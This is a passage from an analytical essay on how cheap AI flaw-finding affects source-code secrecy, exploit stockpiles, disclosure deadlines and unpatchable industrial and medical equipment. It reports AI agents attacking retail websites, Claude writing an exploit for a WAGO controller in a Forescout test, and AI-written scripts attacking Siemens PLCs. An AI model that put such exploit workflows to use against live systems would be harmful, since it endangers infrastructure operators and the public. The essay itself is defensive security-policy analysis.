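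The proof also assumes that testers find flaws independently and at random, and that the maker fixes each one at once. Inexpensive AI search makes both assumptions less realistic. Attackers who use the same model as the maker mostly find flaws the maker has already found, which helps the maker only if it has fixed them. If it has a backlog, hiding the code makes the unfixed flaws harder for attackers to find. Anderson also noted that the symmetry holds only in the long run. When someone publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can quickly search Linux's source for places where it works, but has to build experiments to find them in Windows. A stronger AI model has a similar effect, so keeping code closed may give its maker more time to fix flaws after each new model is released.

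In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A military base that publishes the location of its traps helps only its enemies. Publishing a widely used encryption method mostly helps defenders, because outside experts can improve it and its many users have no other way to learn what needs fixing.

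How much secrecy protects depends largely on whether attackers can learn from repeated attempts. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but later ones will walk around it and can tell others where it is. The owner can restore the surprise by digging new pits between attacks. But a trespasser can pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists.

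Swire argued that secrecy protects mass-market software poorly because attackers can easily test it repeatedly. Dave Aitel (2004), a security researcher, went further in the mailing-list thread *Re: Security & Obscurity*, arguing that anyone with one copy of a program can attack it as often as they like. Swire replied that an attacker cannot do this when the program runs on someone else's computer and access is limited.

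AI agents make repeated attempts easier even against such remote systems. The retail attacker's agents probed each site for hours, and the tool managing them had a permanent memory, a searchable archive of past sessions and a set of skills that it rewrote itself, so it could use what it learned at one shop against the next. The owner of a remote service can still limit the number of attempts, block suspicious visitors or change the defences, but someone searching a downloaded program faces none of these obstacles. Secret decoys also remain useful. One of Amazon's decoy computers recorded the attempt to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the fix, presumably because the attacker took it for a real server.

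Swire also identified three assumptions behind the open-source case: disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to others. AI weakens the first assumption because an agent can read every published file. The other two depend on people fixing flaws and installing the fixes, and both steps are slow.

### Projects that closed their code

Several organisations concluded in 2026 that open code had become too dangerous. In April, Pumfleet announced in *Cal.com is going closed source* that his scheduling software company would close its code after five years as open source. He argued that because AI could now scan a whole program systematically, open source was like handing attackers the blueprints to a vault. The company left a version called Cal.diy open for hobbyists.

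NHS England, which runs the English health service, also moved to make its code private. Its guidance note SDLC-8, circulated on 29 April and quoted in Neowin's *NHS is apparently shutting down most of its open source repos*, required all source code repositories to be "private by default" by 11 May. A source quoted in the article said most repositories would be removed "until we're on top of that risk". OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest post by Sal Kimmich and Simon John, who oppose the closure, links it to flaws that NHS England had learned of through Project Glasswing. Reports of how many repositories NHS England closed ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850.

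Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, objected in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that the code was already public and others had copied it. He added that AI tools can also analyse compiled programs and probe websites. Three days after the NHS deadline, the UK government published guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, that told departments to keep code open unless they could describe a specific, credible route to harm. The guidance accepts that source code gives attackers an advantage, and that AI may increase it, but says this advantage is usually "incremental" compared with weak systems and slow repairs. It also warns that making code private can reduce the urgency to fix it.

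Näder (2026) reported in November that NHS England was still withdrawing code after the guidance was issued. Näder wrote the piece, *Public code does not stay public by itself*, for a group that campaigns for free software.

The point about existing copies is strongest for code that hardly changes. Cal.com says it has rewritten core systems, including its authentication code, so an old copy would mislead an attacker about some of the most important parts. Closing the code also hides new changes, which Anderson considered an advantage of secrecy because most flaws are in recently added code. It can hide fixes too. Firefox users wait a median of 19 days for a fix that attackers can already study, but a website's operator can install one before anyone outside sees it.

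It is uncertain how much the lack of source code slows an AI agent. Anderson cites an older estimate that flaws in mature systems are three to five times as hard to find without it. According to a ZDNet article excerpted on Slashdot, Cal.com quotes the chief executive of Hex Security, who puts the difference at 5 to 10 times, but the excerpt gives no measurement to support that number. Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. BUSBY's flaws in closed programs stayed secret only about 6% longer than those in open ones, and Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits from compiled code, although the patches indicated where to look.

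Even a fivefold difference in cost matters little for weak targets. The retail campaign attacked live websites from outside, so $110 is roughly what it costs to break into a shop whose code is hidden. If publishing the code made that five times cheaper, a shop would become worth attacking at a value of $2,022 instead of $2,110. When experts did the work, the same change would have lowered that threshold from $62,000 to $14,000. Hiding the code therefore no longer protects a small shop, though it may still protect a program that is expensive to search. OpenAI's $1.2 million search of Linux would have cost $6 million if it had taken five times as long without the source code.

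Closing the code also has drawbacks that the threshold doesn't account for. Public bodies can no longer reuse each other's work, and outside researchers stop reporting what they find. An owner who closes the code to gain time should therefore spend that time searching it for flaws. Passwords and encryption keys are different, because no program needs them to be public in order to work. The government guidance says that they should never be in a repository, open or closed, and that internal network addresses should stay out of open ones.

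### What a stockpile of secret flaws is worth

Governments also rely on secrecy when they attack. Anderson observed that the US government prefers to be the first to hear about flaws in some products, so that its agencies can use them for a while. The NSA used the flaw behind EternalBlue this way, then lost control of it.

US agencies decide which software flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a zero-day submits it to a board drawn from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board weighs the flaw's usefulness for spying and policing against the danger to everyone who uses the product. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in an earlier year,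 according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office did not say how many flaws the government kept secret.

The argument for keeping a flaw secret resembles Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone, except that disclosure also deprives the agency of a source of intelligence. It is a respectable argument if others find only 5.7% of secret flaws each year, as Ablon and Bogart estimate.

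Secrecy protects much less as searching speeds up. The chance that a flaw becomes public between yearly reviews rises from 13.5% at the human search rate to 77% at ten times that rate. At the faster rate, a board that reviews a secret flaw once a year would usually find that someone else had already revealed it.

Cheap search also makes each flaw easier to replace. An agency that wants to keep 50 working exploits has to replace about seven a year at the human rate, which costs about $220,000 at $30,000 each. At ten times the rate it would have to replace about 72, but at the $1,280 that OpenAI paid per Linux flaw, the yearly cost would fall to about $93,000. The real saving is probably smaller, because the Linux flaws are less valuable than many of BUSBY's. Still, an agency could move from storing exploits to producing them when needed. Keeping any particular flaw would then be less valuable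 to the agency and more dangerous to the public, and both are reasons to disclose it.

This reasoning applies only to flaws that AI can find. An agency could check by having widely available models search the product for the flaw. If they find it, a rival can too, and the agency should report it. If they repeatedly miss it, the old argument for secrecy still has some force, but the next model might find it, so a careful agency would repeat the test with each major release instead of waiting for the yearly review.

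Exploit prices should follow the same pattern, because buyers pay for the time until a flaw becomes public. An exploit that lasts a tenth as long is worth roughly a tenth as much, and cheaper supply would push the price down further. But exploits for well-defended products could become more expensive if makers use AI to remove the easier flaws. Crowdfense, which buys exploits, advertised up to $3 million for a phone exploit in 2019 and up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024, a rise that began before AI could find such flaws. These offers are maximums and actual sales are secret, so these figures cannot show what happened to prices in 2026.

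Defenders' searches in 2026 have probably destroyed part of every government's stockpile of secret flaws. When Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw that its own agents found, any agency that was secretly using it loses access, whichever country it serves. The effect is uneven, because Anthropic bars companies controlled from China and Russia from using its models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compares this to an export control imposed by a private company. Chinese and Russian makers have had weaker tools for finding and fixing flaws in their own code, so secret flaws in their products have probably lasted longer than those in American ones.

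## How long should a finder wait before publishing a flaw?

Anyone who reports a flaw to the software's maker must decide how long to keep quiet while the maker writes a fix. Many finders wait 90 days and then publish, whether or not a fix exists. In an older practice, the maker chose the date. Google's Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers worked this way for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. Under the 90-day deadline, only 95 of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero had reported by July 2025 became public before users could get a fix.

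If only the finder and the maker know of a flaw, the maker can take its time fixing it. Project Zero set deadlines partly because of growing evidence that attackers were also finding or buying many of the flaws researchers reported. A 90-day wait therefore risks someone else finding the flaw first, which happens about 3.5% of the time at the human rate of discovery.

### Current deadlines

Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline in 2026. Its *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of pending reports, shows a deadline of 28 January 2027 for Apple to fix flaws reported on 30 October. Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero publishes a flaw's details 30 days after the fix, so the details of a flaw fixed on day 47 come out on day 77. A maker with a fix nearly ready can ask for 14 more days.

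Some other finders wait longer. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives makers 120 days. If the maker has no good reason for missing that deadline, the programme publishes a limited advisory with ways to reduce the risk. It allows only 30 to 90 days when the maker's first patch was faulty. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, also sets 120 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45 days by default.

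OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff and AI agents find in other people's software. When the company announced its flaw-hunting agent Aardvark a month later, it said the policy avoids rigid timelines that pressure developers.

The largest change of 2026 came on 16 November, when Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The new deadlines apply to reports made from 1 January 2027.

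| | Project Zero | Anthropic until the end of 2026 | Anthropic from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Time to fix any other flaw | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between the fix and full details | 30 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| Time to fix a flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's reason for cutting the deadline by two-thirds is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It reports more rediscovery as models improve but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the increase justifies the cut. Models can also help write the fixes.

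The new rules have exceptions. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows 14 more days for a maker that is making progress. The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company did not say which deadline those follow.

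### What a shorter deadline gains and costs

In an economic model by Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), a public authority decides how long to keep a flaw secret and the software maker decides when to release a patch. The maker usually takes longer than is best for society because its users bear much of the cost of attacks. The authority can get the patch released sooner by shortening the secret period. Theoretical work of this kind takes the chance that someone finds the flaw as given, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, although cheap search raises that chance.

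A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose the maker uses all the time it gets and releases the fix on the last day. Attackers are also searching, and they find the flaw at a constant daily rate μ. With a deadline of T days, an attacker can secretly use the flaw for an average of

T - (1 - exp(-μT))/μ

days. When μ is small, this is roughly μT²/2. A deadline one-third as long therefore cuts the exposure to about a ninth, because attackers have a third of the time to find the flaw and, if they do, about a third of the time to use it. If an attacker already knows the flaw, the exposure is simply T, which is why finders allow only a week for flaws under attack.

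The table uses a yearly rate of 0.145, calculated from Ablon and Bogart's average. Their figure counts flaws that became public, so using it for attackers is a guess.

| Discovery rate | Secret exposure, 90-day deadline | Secret exposure, 30-day deadline | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate | 1.6 days | 0.2 days | 1.4 |
| Ten times the human rate | 14.3 days | 1.7 days | 12.6 |
| A hundred times the human rate | 65.5 days | 12.5 days | 53.1 |

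The shorter deadline harms users whose software maker misses it. Suppose such a maker needs 14 more days, during which the flaw is public and users have no fix, and that a day of public attacks does five times as much harm as a day of secret ones. Each missed deadline then does as much harm as 70 days of secret exposure. At the human rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 is worthwhile only if it causes no more than 2% of makers to miss it. At ten times that rate the limit is 18%, and at a hundred times it is 76%.

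I invented the 14 days and the factor of five, but the comparison shows why 90 days was reasonable when people did the searching and why it is harder to defend now. It also shows that shorter deadlines work mainly by getting software makers to release fixes sooner. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps only users who can protect themselves another way, such as by switching off the affected feature.

There is some evidence that shorter deadlines lead makers to fix flaws sooner. The Zero Day Initiative found that cutting its deadline from 180 days to 120 helped reduce the time makers took. A 30-day deadline would be much harder to meet. Project Zero's list, as updated on 3 November, includes 84 flaws that it reported in 2026 and at least 30 days before the update. Makers had fixed only 18 of them, about a fifth, within 30 days. They had been promised 90 days and had little reason to rush, so more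 would presumably meet a 30-day deadline. Six flaws had passed the 90-day deadline and were still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

A deadline also has to be believable, because a maintainer who has seen a finder let one pass may not hurry to meet the next. In mid-2026, VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not published after its 90-day deadline passed, and 168 more were due to pass the deadline within a month. In November, Anthropic still had serious unpublished flaws past the deadline and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

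### When the maker has a backlog

A deadline cannot speed up a software maker that is already working as fast as it can. Suppose a volunteer project can fix two flaws a week and receives 40 at once. It needs 20 weeks to fix them all, whatever the deadline. With a 90-day deadline, about 14 flaws become public before they are fixed, and with a 30-day deadline, about 31 do.

Finders can avoid this by sending fewer reports at a time, and Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch. But a 30-day deadline starts only when the finder sends the report. If the finder sends eight flaws a month, the last eight wait four months before the maintainers hear of them, and a rival can find them in the meantime. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

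Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November were still unfixed. Publishing thousands of them on a fixed date would give attackers a list of targets. A finder with many flaws to report can do better by starting with those that widely available models also find, since a rival is most likely to find those.

Deadlines may also change the order in which maintainers fix flaws. Project Zero acknowledges that some software makers have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. This is useful if the reports with deadlines describe the most dangerous flaws, but if every finder sets a 30-day deadline, maintainers can no longer use deadlines to decide what to fix first.

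### Hints, fixes and details

Project Zero has argued that publishing an unfixed flaw makes little difference to attackers in the short term, because its reports usually cover one step of an attack and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a flaw of their own. That argument is weaker now that an AI agent can write some exploits within hours, long before a late fix arrives.

When flaws are easier to find, smaller hints also become more valuable. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product had it and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to help companies that build other makers' code into their own products, because they often learn late that a fix is coming. He did not expect the notices to help attackers, since they contain no technical details.

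The hint that led Chainguard to the PHP flaws contained little more than that. Project Zero's list of 3 November shows 44 open reports, 25 of them in Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes pictures. Attackers already knew that image codecs were a good place to look, and Apple's are closed-source, so the list may not help them much. It could help them more if it named a small open-source library that nobody had thought to search.

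Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains software for the programming language OCaml, thinks that even vaguer clues are now enough to find an exploit. In August 2026 he published a fix for a flaw that let a web request reach files outside the folder a server is meant to share. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that his server's logs showed probes matching the flaw minutes after he made the proposed fix public. Automated scanners constantly try this kind of attack, so the timing may be a coincidence. But his own agents also found the exploit when he told them roughly what the problem was. He concludes that embargoes no longer give open-source projects extra time, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his argument for faster patches and releases.

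After a flaw is fixed, finders hold back the details for 30 or 45 days so that users can install the update first. Project Zero found that attackers quickly work out the details from the patch anyway, while defenders seldom have the resources for the same analysis. Now that a model can do this analysis in hours, withholding the details mostly keeps them from defenders. A finder should therefore publish a description of the flaw, signs of an attack and any temporary protection together with the fix.

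The case for holding back a working proof of concept is stronger. Mythos Preview failed to build full exploits for more than half of the patches it studied, and a ready-made proof of concept might have helped with some of those. Publishing one would also help attackers who cannot afford a model's attempts.

### Flaws that maintainers handle in public

Some projects have begun to drop the wait. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. In the model above, this corresponds to a μ so high that someone else probably knows the flaw already, and an embargo only delays the people who could help fix it. The daily duplicate reports that Tarreau described make such a high μ plausible for Linux.

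The rule treats all AI findings alike. A flaw that an open-weight model finds in one cheap run is close to public, but one that only a restricted model can find, and only after a thousand runs, may stay secret for months. Maintainers cannot easily tell which kind they have. The rule also gives finders who want an embargo a reason not to mention that they used AI.

In October, Stenberg proposed instead that curl handle minor vulnerabilities in the open. An embargo requires maintainers to discuss the flaw privately, prepare a hidden patch and coordinate its release. For a flaw that could do little harm, the protection may not justify that work. Public handling also lets other finders see that the flaw has been reported, which should reduce duplicates. But a project could misjudge a flaw's severity, or an attacker could combine a minor flaw with others, as GLM-5.3 did with two flaws in Firefox.

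### Duties to tell a government

Laws also affect who learns of a flaw before the public does. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, apply from 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the maker must also tell affected users. Makers do not have to report flaws they have merely found, and volunteers who give their software away are largely outside the law.

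Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, makers of network products must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Finders generally may not publish before the maker has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker.

A finder who reports a flaw to a maker in China should therefore assume that a government will know about it within two days. Critics fear that Chinese intelligence agencies can then use such flaws before users have a fix. The European duty creates less of this risk, because attackers already know about the flaw when the authorities hear of it. But any central store of unfixed flaws is a target for thieves, as the NSA's was.

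### What maintainers need from a report

A short deadline leaves less time to review reports, which is where many projects are weakest. If 5% of reports are valid, as at curl in 2025, a maintainer has to read 20 on average to find one real flaw. At two hours each, that takes a full working week before anyone starts on the fix. Curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026, which removed the payment that had encouraged people to submit unchecked AI output.

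Bounty programs have tried to shift the work of checking reports to the finder. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept for reports about its own products and may close AI-written reports that lack one. Google's open-source software program and GitHub's program have adopted similar rules, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of the effect. Requiring proof should help most with memory flaws, but it may exclude reports of real logic flaws. It also puts something close to an attack in each embargoed report, which makes a leak more harmful.

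Lbath and colleagues advise finders to include a proposed fix in each report. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one AI-assisted program and all the Linux fixes that another system adapted for older versions. But in a benchmark test, a language model working alone introduced new flaws with its patches. Maintainers still have to review a proposed patch, and a convincing but incomplete patch may take longer to judge than a plain description of the flaw.

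Some makers want finders to do less before reporting. Anthropic's researchers checked their first Firefox flaw three times and attached a patch before sending it to Mozilla. By then their model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each one. Mozilla employs engineers and has automatic systems for sorting crashes, but most volunteer projects have neither. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders pay for review, patches and fixes to older versions before they pay for more findings.

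## What happens to equipment that cannot be patched quickly?

Anthropic allows a separate disclosure timetable for software that is hard to update, because a 30-day deadline is little use to a power station that restarts its computers once a year. Much of this software is firmware, which is built into devices such as routers, infusion pumps and programmable logic controllers (PLCs). PLCs are small, rugged computers that read a plant's sensors and open its valves. Engineers call equipment that runs physical processes operational technology (OT).

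### Why fixes come late or not at all

Many industrial processes run day and night. Installing new firmware usually means restarting the controller, which stops the equipment it controls, so engineers save updates for planned shutdowns. A factory may shut down once a year, and an oil refinery only every few years. Engineers also test updates more cautiously than an office would, since a faulty one could stop a pump or disable an alarm.

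Safety rules add to the wait. A maker that changes the software in a certified safety system may have to prove again that the system shuts the plant down correctly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it usually doesn't need to review medical device changes that only improve security, although hospitals sometimes assume that the FDA must approve every security fix. The maker still has to check that the device treats patients as before.

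Owners often can't install a fix themselves. Auditors investigating WannaCry noted that some MRI scanners ran Windows XP and that their makers controlled the software, so hospitals could not apply Microsoft's patch. If the maker has stopped supporting the product, no fix will come. In a September 2022 notice to hospitals, the FBI put the working life of medical hardware at 10 to 30 years, and few makers support software for that long. According to Xiao and colleagues, N-days have historically done most of their harm on slow-to-patch equipment like this.

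*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices reachable from the internet. Within 60 days of a flaw becoming public, fewer than 30% had moved to a patched version. Other plants may patch faster, since owners who leave a controller open to the internet may be unusually careless, or more slowly, if their engineers think an isolated controller is safe without patches.

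The FBI's 2022 notice cited research finding that 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical flaws, and that more than 40% of medical devices near the end of their life got few or no security updates. Organisations do somewhat better with network equipment. Verizon's 2025 report found that they had fully fixed about 54% of the exploited flaws in firewalls and similar devices, compared with 38% of exploited flaws in general. The industrial and medical figures are four to nine years old, but patching of ordinary computers slowed in 2025, and there is little reason to think factories and hospitals sped up.

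### Why cheap search matters more here

Many makers of embedded devices build the same networking software into their products, so one flaw can affect hundreds of products. Each maker has to add the fix to its own firmware before owners can install it. In July 2019, the security firm Armis announced 11 flaws, known as URGENT/11, in networking code from VxWorks, an operating system for embedded devices. In December 2020, Armis reported that 97% of the affected industrial devices still lacked the fix.

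Attackers could have exploited many of these flaws for years but rarely did. Security specialists told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT often discouraged hackers. This is to be expected for a controller used in a few hundred small plants, where attackers would have little to gain for the work required.

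For equipment like this, AI's speed at writing exploits matters less than its low cost, which lets attackers write exploits for more flaws. Suppose a plant updates its controllers once a year and fixes come out at random times, so the average fix waits six months. If an exploit writer needs 22 days, the plant is open to attack for an average of 161 days per flaw. If an agent needs 12 hours, the average is 182 days, only 13% more. Now suppose 20 flaws in the controller become public each year, and agents write exploits for ten of them where experts would have written one. Counting each flaw's days separately, the plant's yearly exposure rises from 161 days to 1,820.

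Products that are no longer supported fare worst because flaws found in them stay unfixed. A supported product gets safer as searchers find its flaws, provided the maker fixes them. If an unsupported product has 20 hidden flaws, about three would become public in a year at the human discovery rate from the RAND study, and about 15 at ten times that rate.

### What agents have done with firmware

The security firm Forescout tested whether an AI model could write a working exploit for a closed industrial controller. Its researchers had already written an exploit for a flaw, public since 2021, that some controllers made by the German company WAGO inherited from Nucleus, a shared networking component. They gave Claude that exploit, the compiled firmware of a second WAGO model and a real controller to test on, and asked for an exploit that worked on the second model. Water utilities are among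 the users of programmable logic controllers, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026).

Claude crashed the controller fairly soon but took much longer to run code on it. It followed false leads, several sessions ran out of context, and a researcher had to point it to the right part of the firmware. The final stage took about eight and a half hours of model time over several days and cost $536 in tokens, slightly less than a day of an expert's time would cost. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

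When the researchers tried to extend the exploit into a tool for controlling the device remotely, the model wrote to the wrong part of memory and destroyed the controller.

Two details are more worrying than the overall result. Once the exploit ran, Claude needed only 12 minutes to produce two different working payloads. And when a researcher first asked the model to find the flaw, it identified a different one, which may be previously unknown. Forescout, which sells protection for such devices, set that finding aside without confirming it. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anyone can now download a roughly comparable model, such as GLM-5.2, but they would still need the firmware, a device they can risk breaking and an expert to guide the model.

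### Attacks that need no new flaw

Attackers in 2026 mostly used a simpler method. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which four other US agencies co-signed in August, describes attackers who used internet scanning services to find exposed Siemens controllers. They used AI to write scripts around a free automation library and disguised the scripts as monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and the program that runs the process. Some of the controllers still had default passwords or very little access control.

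Siemens said the advisory described no new flaws in its controllers, only possible misconfiguration and insecure operation, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. The agencies do say, however, that the attackers can also exploit known critical flaws in controllers that lack updates. Forescout says attackers of operational technology often don't need a software flaw, because they can send a controller the same commands an engineer would. For devices that accept such commands from an attacker, a patch may change little, and making flaws easier to find adds less danger than making attack scripts easier to write.

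### Isolation in place of a patch

If an owner can't fix a device, the next best thing is to make it hard to reach. As the auditors remarked after WannaCry, firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations. Suppose an attacker gets into a plant's office network in one attempt out of five, and from there reaches the controllers one time in ten. Isolation then cuts the chance of reaching a controller from near certainty to 2% per attempt. Unlike a patch, it reduces the risk from every flaw in the device, including those that nobody has found yet.

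The NSA and its partners ask owners to block the controllers' programming traffic at the outer firewall and to separate plant networks from office networks. If a plant has to send measurements out, they suggest gateways that let data travel in one direction only.

Isolation is often incomplete. The agencies warn that contractors who installed or maintain the equipment may have remote access that the owner doesn't know about. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuge controllers that had no internet connection, probably on USB sticks. The devices at the network boundary also run software. In a February 2026 fact sheet, the FBI and partner agencies warn that state-backed attackers use firewalls, routers and VPN gateways past the end of support to get into networks and stay there.

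Even so, isolation makes the owner's patching job much easier. A plant may have 400 controllers that it can update only once a year, but only a handful of firewalls. If a firewall has a spare, the plant can update one while the other carries the traffic. This works only if the owner patches the firewalls within days, because an attacker with a new exploit will start with them.

### Between a break-in and a blackout

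An attacker who controls a PLC still has to know what it does. A stored number may set the speed of a pump or the colour of a warning light. The plant may also have mechanical safety valves that no computer can override. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months inside the electricity companies' networks learning how the systems worked. Crews restored the supply within hours by operating substations manually.

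The agencies think the attackers in the Siemens advisory were reading data to understand the plants and prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, says state-backed groups are already mapping control loops, the circuits of sensor, controller and valve that hold a process steady (Lee 2026, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). An AI model that can read a stolen control program could shorten this reconnaissance, though there is no public measurement of how much.

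Attackers' need for process knowledge protects equipment better against precise sabotage than against disruption. Forescout's destroyed controller would be a failure for a spy who wanted lasting access, but would suit an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump. Attacks on US water utilities in July 2026 disrupted operations in some cases, according to CADE's *UK NCSC warns of growing risk from internet-exposed operational technology*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that Iran-backed hackers were suspected. Criminals can disrupt operations without any process knowledge. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast, shut it down after ransomware hit its business computers.

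The amount of harm then depends on how long staff can run equipment by hand. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). A plant in the other 85% can disconnect for a day or two during an attack, but it can't safely stay disconnected for months while waiting for a firmware update.

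### What authorities ask of operators

On 1 May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that have built up over decades. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the agency wants them to start with devices at the edge of the network, then work inwards to cloud services and their own machines. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC also wants them to automate updates where possible, and warned that some older technology may no longer be viable if its owners can't secure it.

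That advice suits offices better than factories, where automatic updates are often impossible. The guidance that the NCSC and partner agencies issued in January 2026 is more useful for industrial networks. Its eight principles include hardening the boundary around the plant, limiting the effect of a break-in and having a plan to isolate the plant. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The Siemens attackers were already doing something like this on a smaller scale in August.

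The US has set firmer rules, but mainly for its federal agencies. In 2019 CISA gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. In 2021 it added a deadline, usually two weeks, for flaws attackers were known to have used. A directive of 10 June 2026, which CISA (2026) presents as harmonising the two earlier ones, replaces severity scores with four questions: whether outsiders can reach the device, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives total control. Tenable, a security company, lists the resulting deadlines.

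| Answers to the four questions | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Yes to all four | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| Reachable, automatable and total control, but no known attacks | 3 days |
| Most other flaws that attackers have used | 14 days |
| Lower-risk mixtures, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of a device outsiders can't reach | 60 days |
| No to all four | The next scheduled upgrade |

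Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. The short deadlines should rarely apply. Paubox reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

The directive also gives agencies a longer deadline to patch a device if they take it off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A plant that shuts down once a year could not meet a three-day limit, but it could disconnect a controller in an afternoon. CISA has "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to follow the directive, according to AFCEA, an association for military and security technology, but CISA can't compel them.

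An earlier directive, from February 2026, covers unsupported network equipment. Federal agencies had three months to list the affected devices at the edge of their networks and must replace those already past support within a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02*, written for water utilities, says the advice applies directly to them, but small utilities must pay for new firewalls themselves.

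Binding North American reliability standards give owners of important grid systems 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. The plan can leave the flaw unpatched for a long time. That is sensible if the system really is isolated, but even 70 days is too long for an exposed system when an AI agent can write some exploits within hours.

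Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers seeking approval for a new medical device that can connect to the internet to show how they will monitor and fix flaws, and to list its software components. The list should help hospitals learn quickly whether a newly announced flaw in a shared component affects their devices. The law doesn't apply to devices that were already on the market, and based on the FBI's estimate of how long the hardware lasts, some of those could stay in use until about 2050.

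### Who has had the strongest models

Makers of widely used software got first access to the best flaw-finding models, while most organisations that run physical infrastructure did not. Project Glasswing's launch partners were nearly all technology companies, with the bank JPMorganChase the main exception. They included Cisco, whose firewalls and routers protect many plants, but none mainly made industrial controllers or medical devices. Outsiders can't tell how many of the unnamed organisations that gained access in June run waterworks, power grids or hospitals.

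The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report based on four discussions with nearly 70 participants, calls for the US government to help bring AI defences into industrial environments. The coalition represents companies that sell such defences, but the gap in industrial defences it describes is real.

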